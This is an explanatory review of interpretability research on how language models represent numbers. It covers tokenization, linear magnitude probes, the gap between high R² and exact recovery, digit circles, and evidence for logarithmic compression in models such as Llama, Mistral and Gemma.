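# Linear magnitude probes and periodic structure in language models' number representations

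## How language models hold numbers and what a linear probe does

Large language models are programs that predict the next piece of a text from the text so far. To make a prediction, a model turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists many times. Interpretability researchers examine the lists to find out what information they contain about the input. Numbers written in the input are convenient to study because each has an exact value, which researchers can compare with the value they read from the lists.

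Researchers often study language models with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal values fitted to estimate a chosen property of the input. Probes for the size of a number score very well on the standard measures. Yet other researchers have found that the same kind of internal values arrange the digits of numbers around circles, a pattern that no single weighted sum can reproduce. Both findings come mainly from models with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters (adjustable values) whose developers have published the weights. Probing requires access to a model's internal values, so Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed seven open models but could test OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 only by asking it questions.

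Yuchi and colleagues also distinguish a number, which is a value, from a numeral, which is a way of writing that value. For example, "570" and "5.7 × 10²" are two numerals for the same number. A language model receives only numerals, so if its internal values contain the size of the number, the model has computed that size or learned it in training.

### Tokens

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. It then replaces each token with an identifier, which is the token's index in the vocabulary and has no meaning of its own. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

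Language models commonly split numerals into tokens in one of two ways. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so 570 is a single token, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit and splits 570 into 5, 7 and 0. Levy and Geva (2024) chose these two models for *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* because of that difference. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) list Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen as using single-digit tokens, and OpenAI's open-weight models as using tokens of one to three digits. Token counts from September 2026 in *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) suggest that two of Anthropic's Claude models also group digits in threes.

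Tokenizers differ in whether they split numerals of more than three digits from the left or the right. Llama 3.1 8B starts from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into that model, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The tokenizer in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) starts from the right and produces 1, 234 and 567, which gives every three-digit token a fixed place value. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) used commas to force right-to-left grouping on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which markedly improved the models' arithmetic.

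Tokenization determines what a model has to do before it can represent a number's magnitude. If 570 is a single token, training can attach information about its size directly to that token. If each digit is a separate token, the model has to combine three tokens, though the number of tokens already gives a rough idea of size. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, but not in Llama 3.

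### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training, called the token's embedding. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines three models: GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. In all three, an embedding has 4,096 entries, so it can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

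The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 in GPT-J and 32 in the other two models. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field. With small technical steps left out:

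vector after layer ℓ = vector after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Because layers add to the stream, what layer 2 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

A model has a separate hidden state for every token at every layer, so a researcher has to choose which to examine. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in Mistral 7B the hidden state for the "5" of 570 contains nothing about the 7 and the 0 that follow. The state for the final "0" can contain all three digits, but only after attention has brought in the other two. Levy and Geva therefore use the state at the numeral's last token, and they leave the first few layers out of their averages because the model needs some layers to combine a numeral's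 tokens. Kumar and colleagues instead use the state at the equals sign of a problem such as "23 × 17 =", the last position before the answer. Results from the two positions are not directly comparable, because the state at the numeral represents an input, while at the equals sign the calculation is already under way.

### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

prediction = w·h + b

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h means that one multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The language model itself stays fixed, and only w and b change during fitting.

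Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, provide the standard recipe for magnitudes. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral models questions of the form "What is the sum of a and b?", with numbers of 2 to 10 digits and 1,000 entries for each length, and saved the hidden states of every layer. The target was log₂ x, the logarithm of the number, because values that run from tens to billions would otherwise let the largest numbers dominate the fit. For 570 the target is about 9.15. For each layer they then chose the w and b that minimise

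Σ (log₂ xᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum is the squared error over the training examples. The added term makes this ridge regression by penalising large weights, with a strength λ that Zhu and colleagues set to 0.1. The penalty is needed because a probe with 4,096 weights and only several thousand examples can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. For the same reason, Zhu and colleagues fitted the probe on 80 percent of the data and kept 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for the final test. Yuchi and colleagues use their validation data to pick the best layer, then report its score on examples that were not used to fit the probe or choose the layer.

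The weights w form a vector in the same space as the hidden states, so researchers call it a direction. The prediction rises at a constant rate as h moves along w and doesn't change when h moves at right angles to it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the prediction therefore depends on position along only one, and two very different hidden states can produce the same prediction. Zhu and colleagues divide w by its length to get a direction d of length 1. Adding α·d to a hidden state raises the probe's prediction by α times the length of w, which they later use to raise a model's answers.

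Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of hidden states varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, called a principal component, accounts for a measurable share of the total variance. Plotting the hidden states along the first two or three components often reveals a shape.

PCA uses no labels, so the number line that *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) reports in the first component does not depend on a researcher supplying the values. A probe is trained on labels for a chosen property and may find that property in a direction that explains little of the variance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) found that probe accuracy does not always correspond to share of variance in image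 models.

### Scoring a probe

Four measures recur in this literature, and they can give very different impressions of the same probe. Suppose that a probe returns these readings for four numbers (in plain values instead of logarithms, to keep the arithmetic simple):

| True number | Probe's reading | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 370 | 380 | 2.7% |
| 470 | 460 | 2.1% |
| 570 | 580 | 1.8% |
| 670 | 660 | 1.5% |

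R² compares the probe's squared errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the average, here 520. The probe's squared errors sum to 400 and the baseline's to 50,000, so R² is 1 − 400/50,000, or 0.992. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for the baseline.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the readings and the true numbers follow a straight line, whatever its slope and starting point. In the example it is 0.997. Some errors that lower R² don't lower the correlation. A probe that returned exactly half of every number would have a correlation of 1 but an R² well below zero.

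Relative error is the size of the difference between a reading and the true number, as a share of the true number. Papers usually report its median, which is about 1.9 percent here. Zhu and colleagues measure the share of readings within 1 percent of the true number, which is zero for the four readings in the table.

Exact recovery is the share of numbers that the probe returns without error. It is zero in the example. Levy and Geva apply this standard by counting a number as correct only if all its digits are correct.

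The gap between 0.992 and zero arises because the two measures judge errors by different standards. R² compares the errors with the spread of the numbers in the test, so a wide spread makes almost any error look small. The base-2 logarithms of numbers from 2 to 10 digits span about 30 units. A probe that missed each logarithm by 0.1 would score an R² above 0.999, but it would read 570 as 532 or 611.

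### Readable and used

A successful probe shows that a property can be computed from a hidden state by a weighted sum, but not that the model uses the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method, because researchers fit the probe after the model is trained and its score does not involve the model's own output. Barez and colleagues point out that, because the residual stream is additive, a hidden state can retain information from early processing that no later layer uses.

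Zhu and colleagues found that a probe could recover an input number from Llama 2 7B's hidden states at any later token in the question, including ordinary words. They then ran Mistral 7B on addition problems and replaced its hidden states, one position at a time, with states from a run in which the first number was different. Replacing the states at the digits changed the answer, but replacing those at ordinary words had almost no effect, except at the last token of the prompt, where the model appears to assemble its result. The experiments used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of what a probe can recover is a copy that the calculation does not use.

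Establishing use takes an intervention, a change to a hidden state in the middle of a run. A researcher can swap in a state from another input, as in that experiment, or push the state along a direction and check whether the answer grows. Another option is to erase the direction by replacing h with

h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

after which the probe returns the constant b for every number. If the model's answers then deteriorate, the erased component contributed to them. The reverse inference is weaker, Barez and colleagues warn, because a model may hold the same information elsewhere and carry on unharmed.

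Far fewer findings pass stricter tests. Kumar and colleagues examined quantities that arise in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and partial products, across several layers of their three models. Before any adjustment of the hidden states, 89 percent of 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity passed their test of readability. They then tested whether the states formed a definite shape, whether that shape belonged to the quantity rather than a related one, and whether the output depended on it. They could judge whether the shape belonged to the quantity in 1,330 cases, of which 46 passed all four tests. They consider this count conservative because a case had to meet a threshold at every stage.

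### One number, two readings

A researcher can probe the hidden state at the last token of the numeral 570 in two ways. A single direction like the one Zhu and colleagues fitted gives a value near 9.15, the base-2 logarithm of about 570, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish 570 from 560 or 585. Three probes like those Levy and Geva fitted, one for each digit, give 5, 7 and 0.

Each of those three probes has two outputs instead of one, which together give an angle. The ten values of a digit lie around a circle, with 7 at seven tenths of a full turn and 9 next to 0. A straight line can't reproduce that arrangement because it puts 9 and 0 at opposite ends. A circle fits in a plane, so the probe can recover it with one weighted sum for each axis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe such features as linear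 in that they occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace, but nonlinear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

The line and the circles can easily fit in the same 4,096-dimensional space, since a line takes up one dimension and three circles take up at most six. It is unclear why the line gives only an approximate size when the model holds the digits so precisely, and whether the model relies on the line or the circles to compare 570 with 580 or add 1 to 570.

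## What a single magnitude direction recovers, and how precisely

A probe along a single direction usually recovers a number's order of magnitude and, in simple prompts, its first digit and part of the second. It rarely recovers the exact number.

### Input numbers in addition problems

Zhu and colleagues ran the basic experiment on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, which all split numerals into single digits. Their 9,000 addition problems each contain two numbers of the same length. They fitted separate probes for the first and second numbers, each at its last digit, and for the model's own answer, at the last token of the prompt.

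The correlation and R² were very high for all three at every layer, dipping only slightly in the late layers. Yet at every layer, fewer than half of the readings came within 1 percent of the true number. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe. Even a reading within 1 percent may not identify the exact number, since for 570 it can lie anywhere between 564.3 and 575.7.

The probe's precision varies by layer. Zhu and colleagues plotted its readings for Llama 2 7B against the true numbers at three layers. At layer 0, the first after the embedding, the points form horizontal bands by digit length, so the probe gives nearly the same value for many different five-digit numbers. By layer 10 the points lie close to the diagonal, but at layer 30 they are scattered again. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates a number's size from how many tokens it has and then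 refines the estimate, with some loss along the way.

The bands help to explain why R² is already so high at the first layer. On the log₂ scale, each extra digit adds about 3.32. With nine equally common lengths, the differences between lengths contribute a variance of about 73.6, while numbers of the same length vary by only about 0.72. A probe that returned nothing but the average for each length would therefore have an R² of

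73.6 / (73.6 + 0.72) ≈ 0.990

although its readings would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. At the other extreme, suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution and that exactly half of the readings fall within 1 percent. R² would then be about 0.999994. Almost everything that matters about precision happens in the last hundredth of the scale, where two curves on a plot are hard to tell apart.

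The probes recover more than a number's length. In a control experiment, Zhu and colleagues paired each problem with a random third number of the same length that did not appear in the prompt, and trained probes to predict it from the same hidden states. Those probes could use only the length, and their errors were consistently larger than those of the probes for the real inputs.

A further test used eight-digit numbers and probed for the value of the digits read so far. At the "3" of 12345678, for instance, the target was 123. The probes could read this running value at every digit, and their R² and correlation stayed steady as the number grew. The share of readings within 1 percent fell markedly, though less in Mistral than in the two Llama models. Mistral's probes were more accurate on every measure, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama's were no better than the 7-billion one's. Mistral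 was also the best of the three at addition. Three models are too few to establish a link between probe accuracy and addition, but the results suggest that precision varies more between model families than with size.

### Mixed notations and scientific papers

These addition problems contain only integers, always in the same sentence. Yuchi and colleagues asked whether one direction can also recover magnitude from numbers written in two different notations. They built 11,200 questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" Each pair started as two numbers of two to nine digits, one of which was converted to scientific notation. They fitted ridge probes at the last token of each numeral to predict log₂ of its value.

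In Mistral 7B, the best layer gave an R² above 0.998 for both notations together, with a relative error of about 2.3 percent. The probe has to see both notations in training, because one fitted to a single notation does much worse on the other. To get this figure, Yuchi and colleagues take the median m of the absolute errors on the log₂ scale and convert it into a ratio:

relative error = 2^m − 1

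A median error of 2.3 percent corresponds to m ≈ 0.033. Half of the readings have larger errors, and the median does not show how much larger.

The probe was far less accurate on scientific papers. Yuchi and colleagues ran whole papers through the model, collected the hidden states at 5,000 numerals and fitted the probe on 4,000 of them. On new numerals, the correlation fell to 0.71 and R² to 0.51, while the median relative error rose to 19.06 percent. For a true value of 570, a typical estimate would be about 479 or 679.

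An R² of 0.51 seems too low for a probe that gets half of its estimates within 19 percent of the true value. If the errors were normally distributed, both figures could hold only if about two thirds of the numbers lay within a factor of 1.45 of their average, which is hard to believe of numerals from scientific papers. More likely, the probe is tolerably accurate on most numbers and very inaccurate on a minority. Because R² depends on squared errors, a few huge errors can lower it sharply while barely affecting the median error.

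Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many different roles, which the model may represent in different subspaces that one direction cannot cover. They also attribute the 2.3 percent on synthetic questions to overfitting to a very specific prompt format. The amount of data may also matter, since the probe for papers had 4,000 examples for its 4,096 weights, whereas the synthetic set had 8,000 training questions with two numerals each.

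Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found a similar gap with a sinusoidal probe, a classifier that predicts integers using weights derived from sine waves. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes fitted to numbers in ordinary text, such as quantities and timestamps, also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes fitted to arithmetic prompts did not work on ordinary text. A probe's precision on a single template is therefore a poor guide to how well it would recover numbers elsewhere.

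Yuchi and colleagues also tested whether the regression probe could rank the two numbers in a question by picking the one with the larger reading. This worked well for numbers that differed by more than a factor of two and got worse below that. It did no better than chance when the log₂ ratio was under 0.2, which means that the numbers were within about 15 percent of each other, such as 570 and 650.

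That result is worse than an error of 2.3 percent would suggest. If the errors were normal and independent, readings that accurate would put two numbers 10 percent apart in the right order about 98 percent of the time. The set-up may explain part of the difference, since the ranking test covered all seven open models and numbers with decimal fractions, while the 2.3 percent is for Mistral at its best layer on integers. A small constant offset between the two notations would also cause errors in ranking close pairs, because every pair has one number in each notation.

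Yuchi and colleagues fitted another linear probe at the last token of the question to predict log₂(a/b). The sign of its prediction identified the larger number more accurately than comparing two separate magnitude readings did, in every model and at every ratio. The hidden states at the end of the question therefore contain more information about which number is larger than the two magnitude readings preserve.

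### From R² to exact recovery

How good would a probe have to be to return exact integers? Suppose that it reads the integers from 0 to 999, all equally common, and that one rounds its output. These integers have a standard deviation of 288.7, so the standard deviation of the errors is

σ = 288.7 × √(1 − R²)

A reading rounds correctly if its error is smaller than 0.5. With normal errors centred on zero, this happens for a share of

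2Φ(0.5/σ) − 1

of the numbers, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| R² | Standard deviation of the errors | Share that rounds correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 28.9 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 9.1 | 4.4% |
| 0.9999 | 2.9 | 14% |
| 0.99999 | 0.91 | 42% |
| 0.999999 | 0.29 | 92% |

An R² of 0.999 would pass for near-perfect in most fields, and here it leaves about 96 of every 100 numbers wrong.

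The calculation depends on how the errors are distributed. A probe that returned 999 of the 1,000 integers perfectly and missed the remaining one by 289 would also have an R² of 0.999, so R² alone doesn't determine how many integers a probe recovers exactly. The errors of linear magnitude probes look much more like a normal distribution, spread over most of the numbers.

The absolute error of a log-magnitude probe grows with the number. At 570, a median error of 2.3 percent is about 13, so typical readings are 557 and 583. If the errors are normally distributed, the probe returns exactly 570 about 2 percent of the time and ranks 570 below 580 only about 64 percent of the time. Below about 22, the same relative error is less than half a unit, so rounding usually gives the right integer. At 570 million, it is about 13 million. The probe resolves a similar number of leading digits at every size,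 which is enough to estimate a number but not to do arithmetic with it.

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) ran the rounding test on real models. They used the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model has only one embedding per integer, so they fitted the probes on some integers and tested them on others. They rounded the outputs of two single-direction probes, one for the value and one for its logarithm, and compared their accuracy with that of a sinusoidal probe. The sinusoidal probe was the most accurate and recovered nearly every integer in most of the models, with OLMo 2 32B as the main exception. The embedding therefore usually contains the exact value even when a single direction misses it.

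R² depends on the spread of the target, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaMA 3.1-8B sequences of numbers between 0 and 999 that rise or fall in steps of 1 to 9. Partway through, the steps start to repeat in the same order. After layer 7, a linear probe could recover one of the earlier steps with an R² above 0.8. Steps between −9 and 9 have a standard deviation of only about 5.6. If the probe's errors are normally distributed, an R² of 0.8 means they have a standard deviation of about 2.5, and the probe gives the exact step about 16 percent of the time. That is nearly four times as often as a probe with an R² of 0.999 would give the exact number on the integers up to 999.

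Those probes probably recover less than the representations contain. Chowdhury and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 4,500 examples without the ridge penalty, which makes a probe prone to fitting chance patterns.

In the same study, a model's own answers had a high R² without being exact. Chowdhury and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B predict the thirtieth number in 10,000 such sequences. The predictions had an R² of 0.9958, which they interpret as strong pattern recognition, and a mean absolute error of 4.27. If all step sizes are about equally common, repeating the last number would give a mean absolute error of about 5. Its R² would also be above 0.99 if the standard deviation of the correct answers is more than about 56. So the high R² mostly reflects that the model's predictions stay near the last number. The model solved some sequences exactly, and the later experiments use 100 of these,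 but neither score measures how often it did so.

### The number a model is about to generate

When a model writes a number digit by digit, the size of the answer isn't settled until the model stops. An answer that begins with 5 could still be 5, 57 or 570,000. The third probe of Zhu and colleagues tests whether the hidden states already contain the whole number before the first digit appears, by predicting the model's own answer from the last token of the prompt. As with the probes for the inputs, the correlation was very high, but fewer than half of the readings were within 1 percent.

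In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama 2 7B a comma-separated series of numbers and had it forecast the continuation 100 times. They then used the hidden states at the end of the input to predict the mean and median of those 100 forecasts, and the number the model writes when it always picks the most likely token.

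Their probe uses small neural networks rather than a single direction. Its input is the hidden states of the last eight layers, 32,768 values in all. One network predicts the order of magnitude and another estimates the value on that scale. The first was right more than 90 percent of the time. Some of this accuracy may come straight from the input, because the next number in a series usually has the same order of magnitude as those before it.

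A test on series with values between −1 and 1 is more informative, because Piskorz and colleagues compared the probe with simple guesses. In predicting the mean of the model's continuations, the probe had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series and 0.087 for repeating its last value. In predicting the number the model writes when it always picks the most likely token, the probe had a mean squared error of 0.015, so it was typically off by about 0.12. These inputs have four decimal places, so the probe gets close to the number but doesn't recover most of its digits.

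The hidden states also contain information about how widely the model's continuations vary. Piskorz and colleagues fitted a similar probe to predict ranges, and its 90 percent ranges contained between 90.5 and 91.3 percent of the continuations on synthetic series. As with the magnitude probes, accuracy fell on data unlike the training data. The ranges from a probe fitted only to synthetic series contained 67.7 percent of the continuations on real ones.

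On the same model and data, an ordinary neural network trained to predict the logarithm had an error of 0.040, compared with 0.015 for the two-part probe. Because the error depends so much on the probe's design, the two-part probe's success doesn't show that a single direction holds the upcoming number with similar precision.

Štefánik and colleagues also found that the type of probe matters when recovering the results of arithmetic. They used prompts such as "The result of x₁ + x₂ is" for the four basic operations and fitted several kinds of probe to the correct result, whether or not the model went on to write it. Their sinusoidal probe matched or outperformed the others, including linear ones, and recovered more than 80 percent of the products exactly.

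All these probes show only that the number is available. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, intervened in Google's Gemma 4 12B to test whether the model uses it. The model solved addition and subtraction problems, given as text or images, with results up to 99, and wrote its answers one digit at a time. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from a problem with a different answer. They had to replace 22 dimensions to keep at least 90 percent of the effect of replacing 32. With those 22 replaced, the model wrote the other problem's full answer in 69 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the problem type.

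Juan and colleagues then split the 22 dimensions into two groups. Nine line up with the directions that the output layer uses to choose among the ten digits, and the other 13 have no direct effect on that choice. The researchers set the nine to match an answer such as 52 and the 13 to match one such as 57. The model still wrote the 5, with a probability of 0.965. At the next position, 7 was its most likely digit in 77.6 percent of cases. So the hidden state contained the second digit before the model wrote the first, in dimensions that a probe for the next digit alone would miss. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, showed the same pattern.

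## Whether the recovered scale is linear, logarithmic or only an ordering

A probe can recover a number's approximate size without showing how the model spaces numbers. The direction it finds could place 10, 20 and 1,000 in proportion to their values, in proportion to their logarithms, or only in the right order. Measurements on models of up to about 9 billion parameters favour a roughly logarithmic scale over a linear one, but they don't clearly distinguish a logarithmic scale from a simple ranking. The same hidden states may also represent digits as points on a circle, which these measurements don't rule out.

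### Three claims about spacing

Let p(x) be the position of the number x along some direction, with constants a and c, where c is positive. The three claims are:

- linear in the value: p(x) = a + c·x
- linear in the logarithm: p(x) = a + c·log x
- order only: p(x) > p(y) whenever x > y

On a linear scale, the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 510 to 520. On a logarithmic scale, it is as long as the step from 500 to 1,000, because both steps double the number. An ordering allows steps of any length, so any linear or logarithmic scale is also an ordering.

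Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, formally define the order claim. They study facts such as people's birth years rather than numerals in a prompt. They say a property has a linear representation if the difference between any two of its representations is a multiple of one shared vector u. "Linear" here means only that the points lie on one line, with any spacing between them. The representation is also monotonic if larger quantities always get larger multiples.

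Zhu and colleagues use "linearly" in yet another sense in the title of their paper, *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They mean that a linear probe does as well as a small neural network. Their target was log₂ x in every experiment, and they never tested whether the values themselves are evenly spaced. Later papers nevertheless cite their work as evidence for even spacing. AlQuabeh and colleagues cite it for the assumption that models represent numbers "in a uniform linear fashion". Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, credits it with finding that a linear target fits better than a logarithmic one, a comparison Zhu and colleagues did not make. Much of the apparent dispute between "linear" and "logarithmic" findings comes from this misreading.

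Kadlčík and colleagues fit probes for both the value and its logarithm, and took the greater accuracy of their sinusoidal probe as contradicting Zhu and colleagues. But they measured accuracy by exact recovery, and Zhu and colleagues had already found that a linear probe couldn't recover numbers exactly. A low score for exact recovery doesn't show whether the model's spacing is closer to linear or logarithmic.

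A linear probe looks for a direction that follows the chosen target, and the same hidden states can contain directions for several targets. If one entry of a hidden state held x and another held log x, linear probes for both would fit perfectly. To find out how a model spaces numbers overall, researchers have to look at the distances between whole hidden states, or at a direction they found without supplying the numbers' values.

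### Which numbers can separate the claims

The choice of test numbers matters as much as the method. The table shows where the two middle numbers of a set would fall on a line from 0 (the smallest number) to 1 (the largest).

| Numbers | Spaced by value | Spaced by logarithm | Spaced by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.14, 0.43 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.50, 0.79 | 0.33, 0.67 |
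| 570, 580, 590, 600 | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.34, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 1, 200, 210, 1,000 | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.33, 0.67 |

Logarithm and rank give the same relative spacing for 1, 2, 4 and 8, as do value and rank for any evenly spaced numbers. If evenly spaced numbers also span a narrow range, such as 570 to 600, all three give almost the same spacing, because a short piece of a logarithmic curve is almost straight. The uneven gaps in the last set separate the three scales. Its members 200 and 210 are close together in value and logarithm but a full rank apart, and the pair is near the bottom of the line by value and near the top by logarithm.

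Zhu and colleagues' data contain equally many numbers of each length, so they resemble the first row. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, the logarithm and the rank within the sample correlate at about 0.9995. A scale that recorded only rank would therefore fit their logarithmic target with an R² of about 0.999.

The precision of the readings can still distinguish a logarithmic scale from a rank scale. On numbers distributed in this way, readings from a rank scale would typically be off by about 19 percent, whereas Yuchi and colleagues got a median error of 2.3 percent from Mistral 7B on a similar range. So their fitted direction probably follows the logarithm and not just the rank. But the fitting procedure searched for such a direction, so finding one doesn't show that the model's overall spacing is logarithmic.

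### A number line found without labels

In a February 2025 paper, AlQuabeh and colleagues avoided that problem by using PCA, which needs no labels. They gave six models prompts in which each number repeats after an equals sign, such as "7=7, 103=103, 992=992, 1012=", and kept the cases the model completed correctly. They then projected the hidden states at the last equals sign onto the first principal component, at the layer where that component explained the most variance.

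The numbers came in groups. The first group was 1 to 20, and the later ones lay around powers of ten, for example from 981 to 1,020. AlQuabeh and colleagues averaged the positions in each group and fitted the gaps between successive averages with

gap i = α·βⁱ

Their scaling index β is the factor by which the gap between successive powers of ten grows at each step. If positions are linear in the value x, each gap is ten times the last and β is 10. If they are linear in the logarithm of x, all gaps are equal and β is 1. A β below 1 means the compression is stronger than logarithmic. Values between 1 and 10 correspond to a power of x with exponent log₁₀ β, so a β of 2 means that positions grow roughly as x^0.30.

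AlQuabeh and colleagues measured order separately with Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when all the numbers are in the correct order. They then repeated the analysis with partial least squares (PLS), a supervised method for finding the direction that varies most closely with a given target.

| Model | ρ, PCA | β, PCA | ρ, PLS | β, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 2.62 |
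| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 14.87 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.93 |

With PCA, every β is far closer to 1 than to 10. Even the highest, 1.33, corresponds to an exponent of only 0.12. Unlike in the other models, the first component in Llama 3.1 8B follows numerical order only weakly (ρ = 0.41), so its β of 1.14 is hard to interpret as the spacing of a number line. The first component also accounts for only 31 to 60 percent of the variance, depending on the model, so much of the difference between hidden states lies in other directions.

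With PLS, β is higher in every model. AlQuabeh and colleagues explain that a supervised method favours agreement with its target over the original spacing. The target matters a great deal because they gave PLS the numbers themselves, not their logarithms. When the groups sit at powers of ten, nearly all the variance of the raw values comes from the largest group. The direction that varies most closely with those values will tend to separate that group from the others, which makes the last gap large and raises β. For Mistral, β exceeds 10, but it is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 8.28.

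AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that linear probes can hide the compression, but this applies to probes for the raw value. A probe for log₂ x has the compression built into its target, so their result is compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues.

The groups also limit the conclusion because the logarithm, the rank and the average number of digits all rise in equal steps from one power of ten to the next. A β of 1 would therefore fit a model that represented only the length of a numeral. AlQuabeh and colleagues tried to address this possibility with a control on letter strings. The PCA result is good evidence against evenly spaced values, but it can't show that the scale is specifically logarithmic.

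Their test on real facts adds little to the case. For people's birth years in Llama 3.1 8B, PLS gave a β of 0.50, which they interpret as strong compression. But the logarithm of the year is nearly linear over a few centuries, so a logarithmic scale would give a β of about 0.95 for the years 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000. Something other than a logarithmic scale must have produced the much lower figure, perhaps the way they grouped the answers.

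### Distances between 26 numbers

Cacioli compared distances between whole hidden states, so the result doesn't depend on finding one direction. The main models were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. Each received 26 numbers in five sentences, such as "The number [N] is a quantity":

1 to 9, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000

Cacioli averaged the hidden states for each number over the five sentences and measured the distance between every pair of averages, 325 distances per layer. Three formulas then competed to predict them:

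- linear: d = a + b·|n₁ − n₂|
- logarithmic: d = a + b·|log n₁ − log n₂|
- power law: d = a + b·|n₁^k − n₂^k|, with the exponent k fitted to the data

The logarithmic formula fit better than the linear one at all 16 layers Cacioli chose in advance, in both models and with both distance measures. At Llama 3's best-fitting layers, the logarithmic formula had an R² of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear one.

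The fitted power law had an exponent of about 0.01. At that value, n^k is approximately 1 + k·log n, so the curve is practically a logarithm. The logarithm also fit best at every main layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later, but less clearly. Its R² reached only about 0.54 at the middle layers.

Digit count could in principle produce the same pattern, since a number's logarithm rises with its number of digits. Cacioli therefore partitioned the variance in the distances, attributing 55 to 63 percent to log-magnitude and 8 to 15 percent to digit count. This is stronger evidence than AlQuabeh and colleagues could get from powers of ten, because Cacioli's 26 numbers include several of the same length, such as 20 and 90.

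The frequency of numbers in training data might explain the compression, but Cacioli found evidence against this. Cacioli counted about 6 million integers in web text and found that frequency falls roughly as n^−0.77. The logarithm of frequency is therefore linear in log n, so a model that spaced numbers by log frequency would produce the same distances. But when Cacioli tested nouns with matching frequencies, the distances between them depended on meaning and hardly at all on frequency.

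Frequency may still shape the scale during training. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues calculated β for nine models trained on four documented collections of text (*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*). Models had less compressed number lines when large numbers were relatively more common in their training data. This is a correlation, and showing that the frequencies cause the compression would require an experiment that changes the training data.

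The comparison with human number sense, which motivates much of this work, holds only in part. In people and animals, the uncertainty of an estimate grows in proportion to the number. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for the same pattern in how much the hidden state for a number varies between the five sentences. Along the first principal component, the variation shrank as numbers grew. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the fitted trend implies that the variation is about a quarter as large at 1,000 as at 1. These results show no sign of the biological pattern, although variation between five sentences is not the same as noise in a brain.

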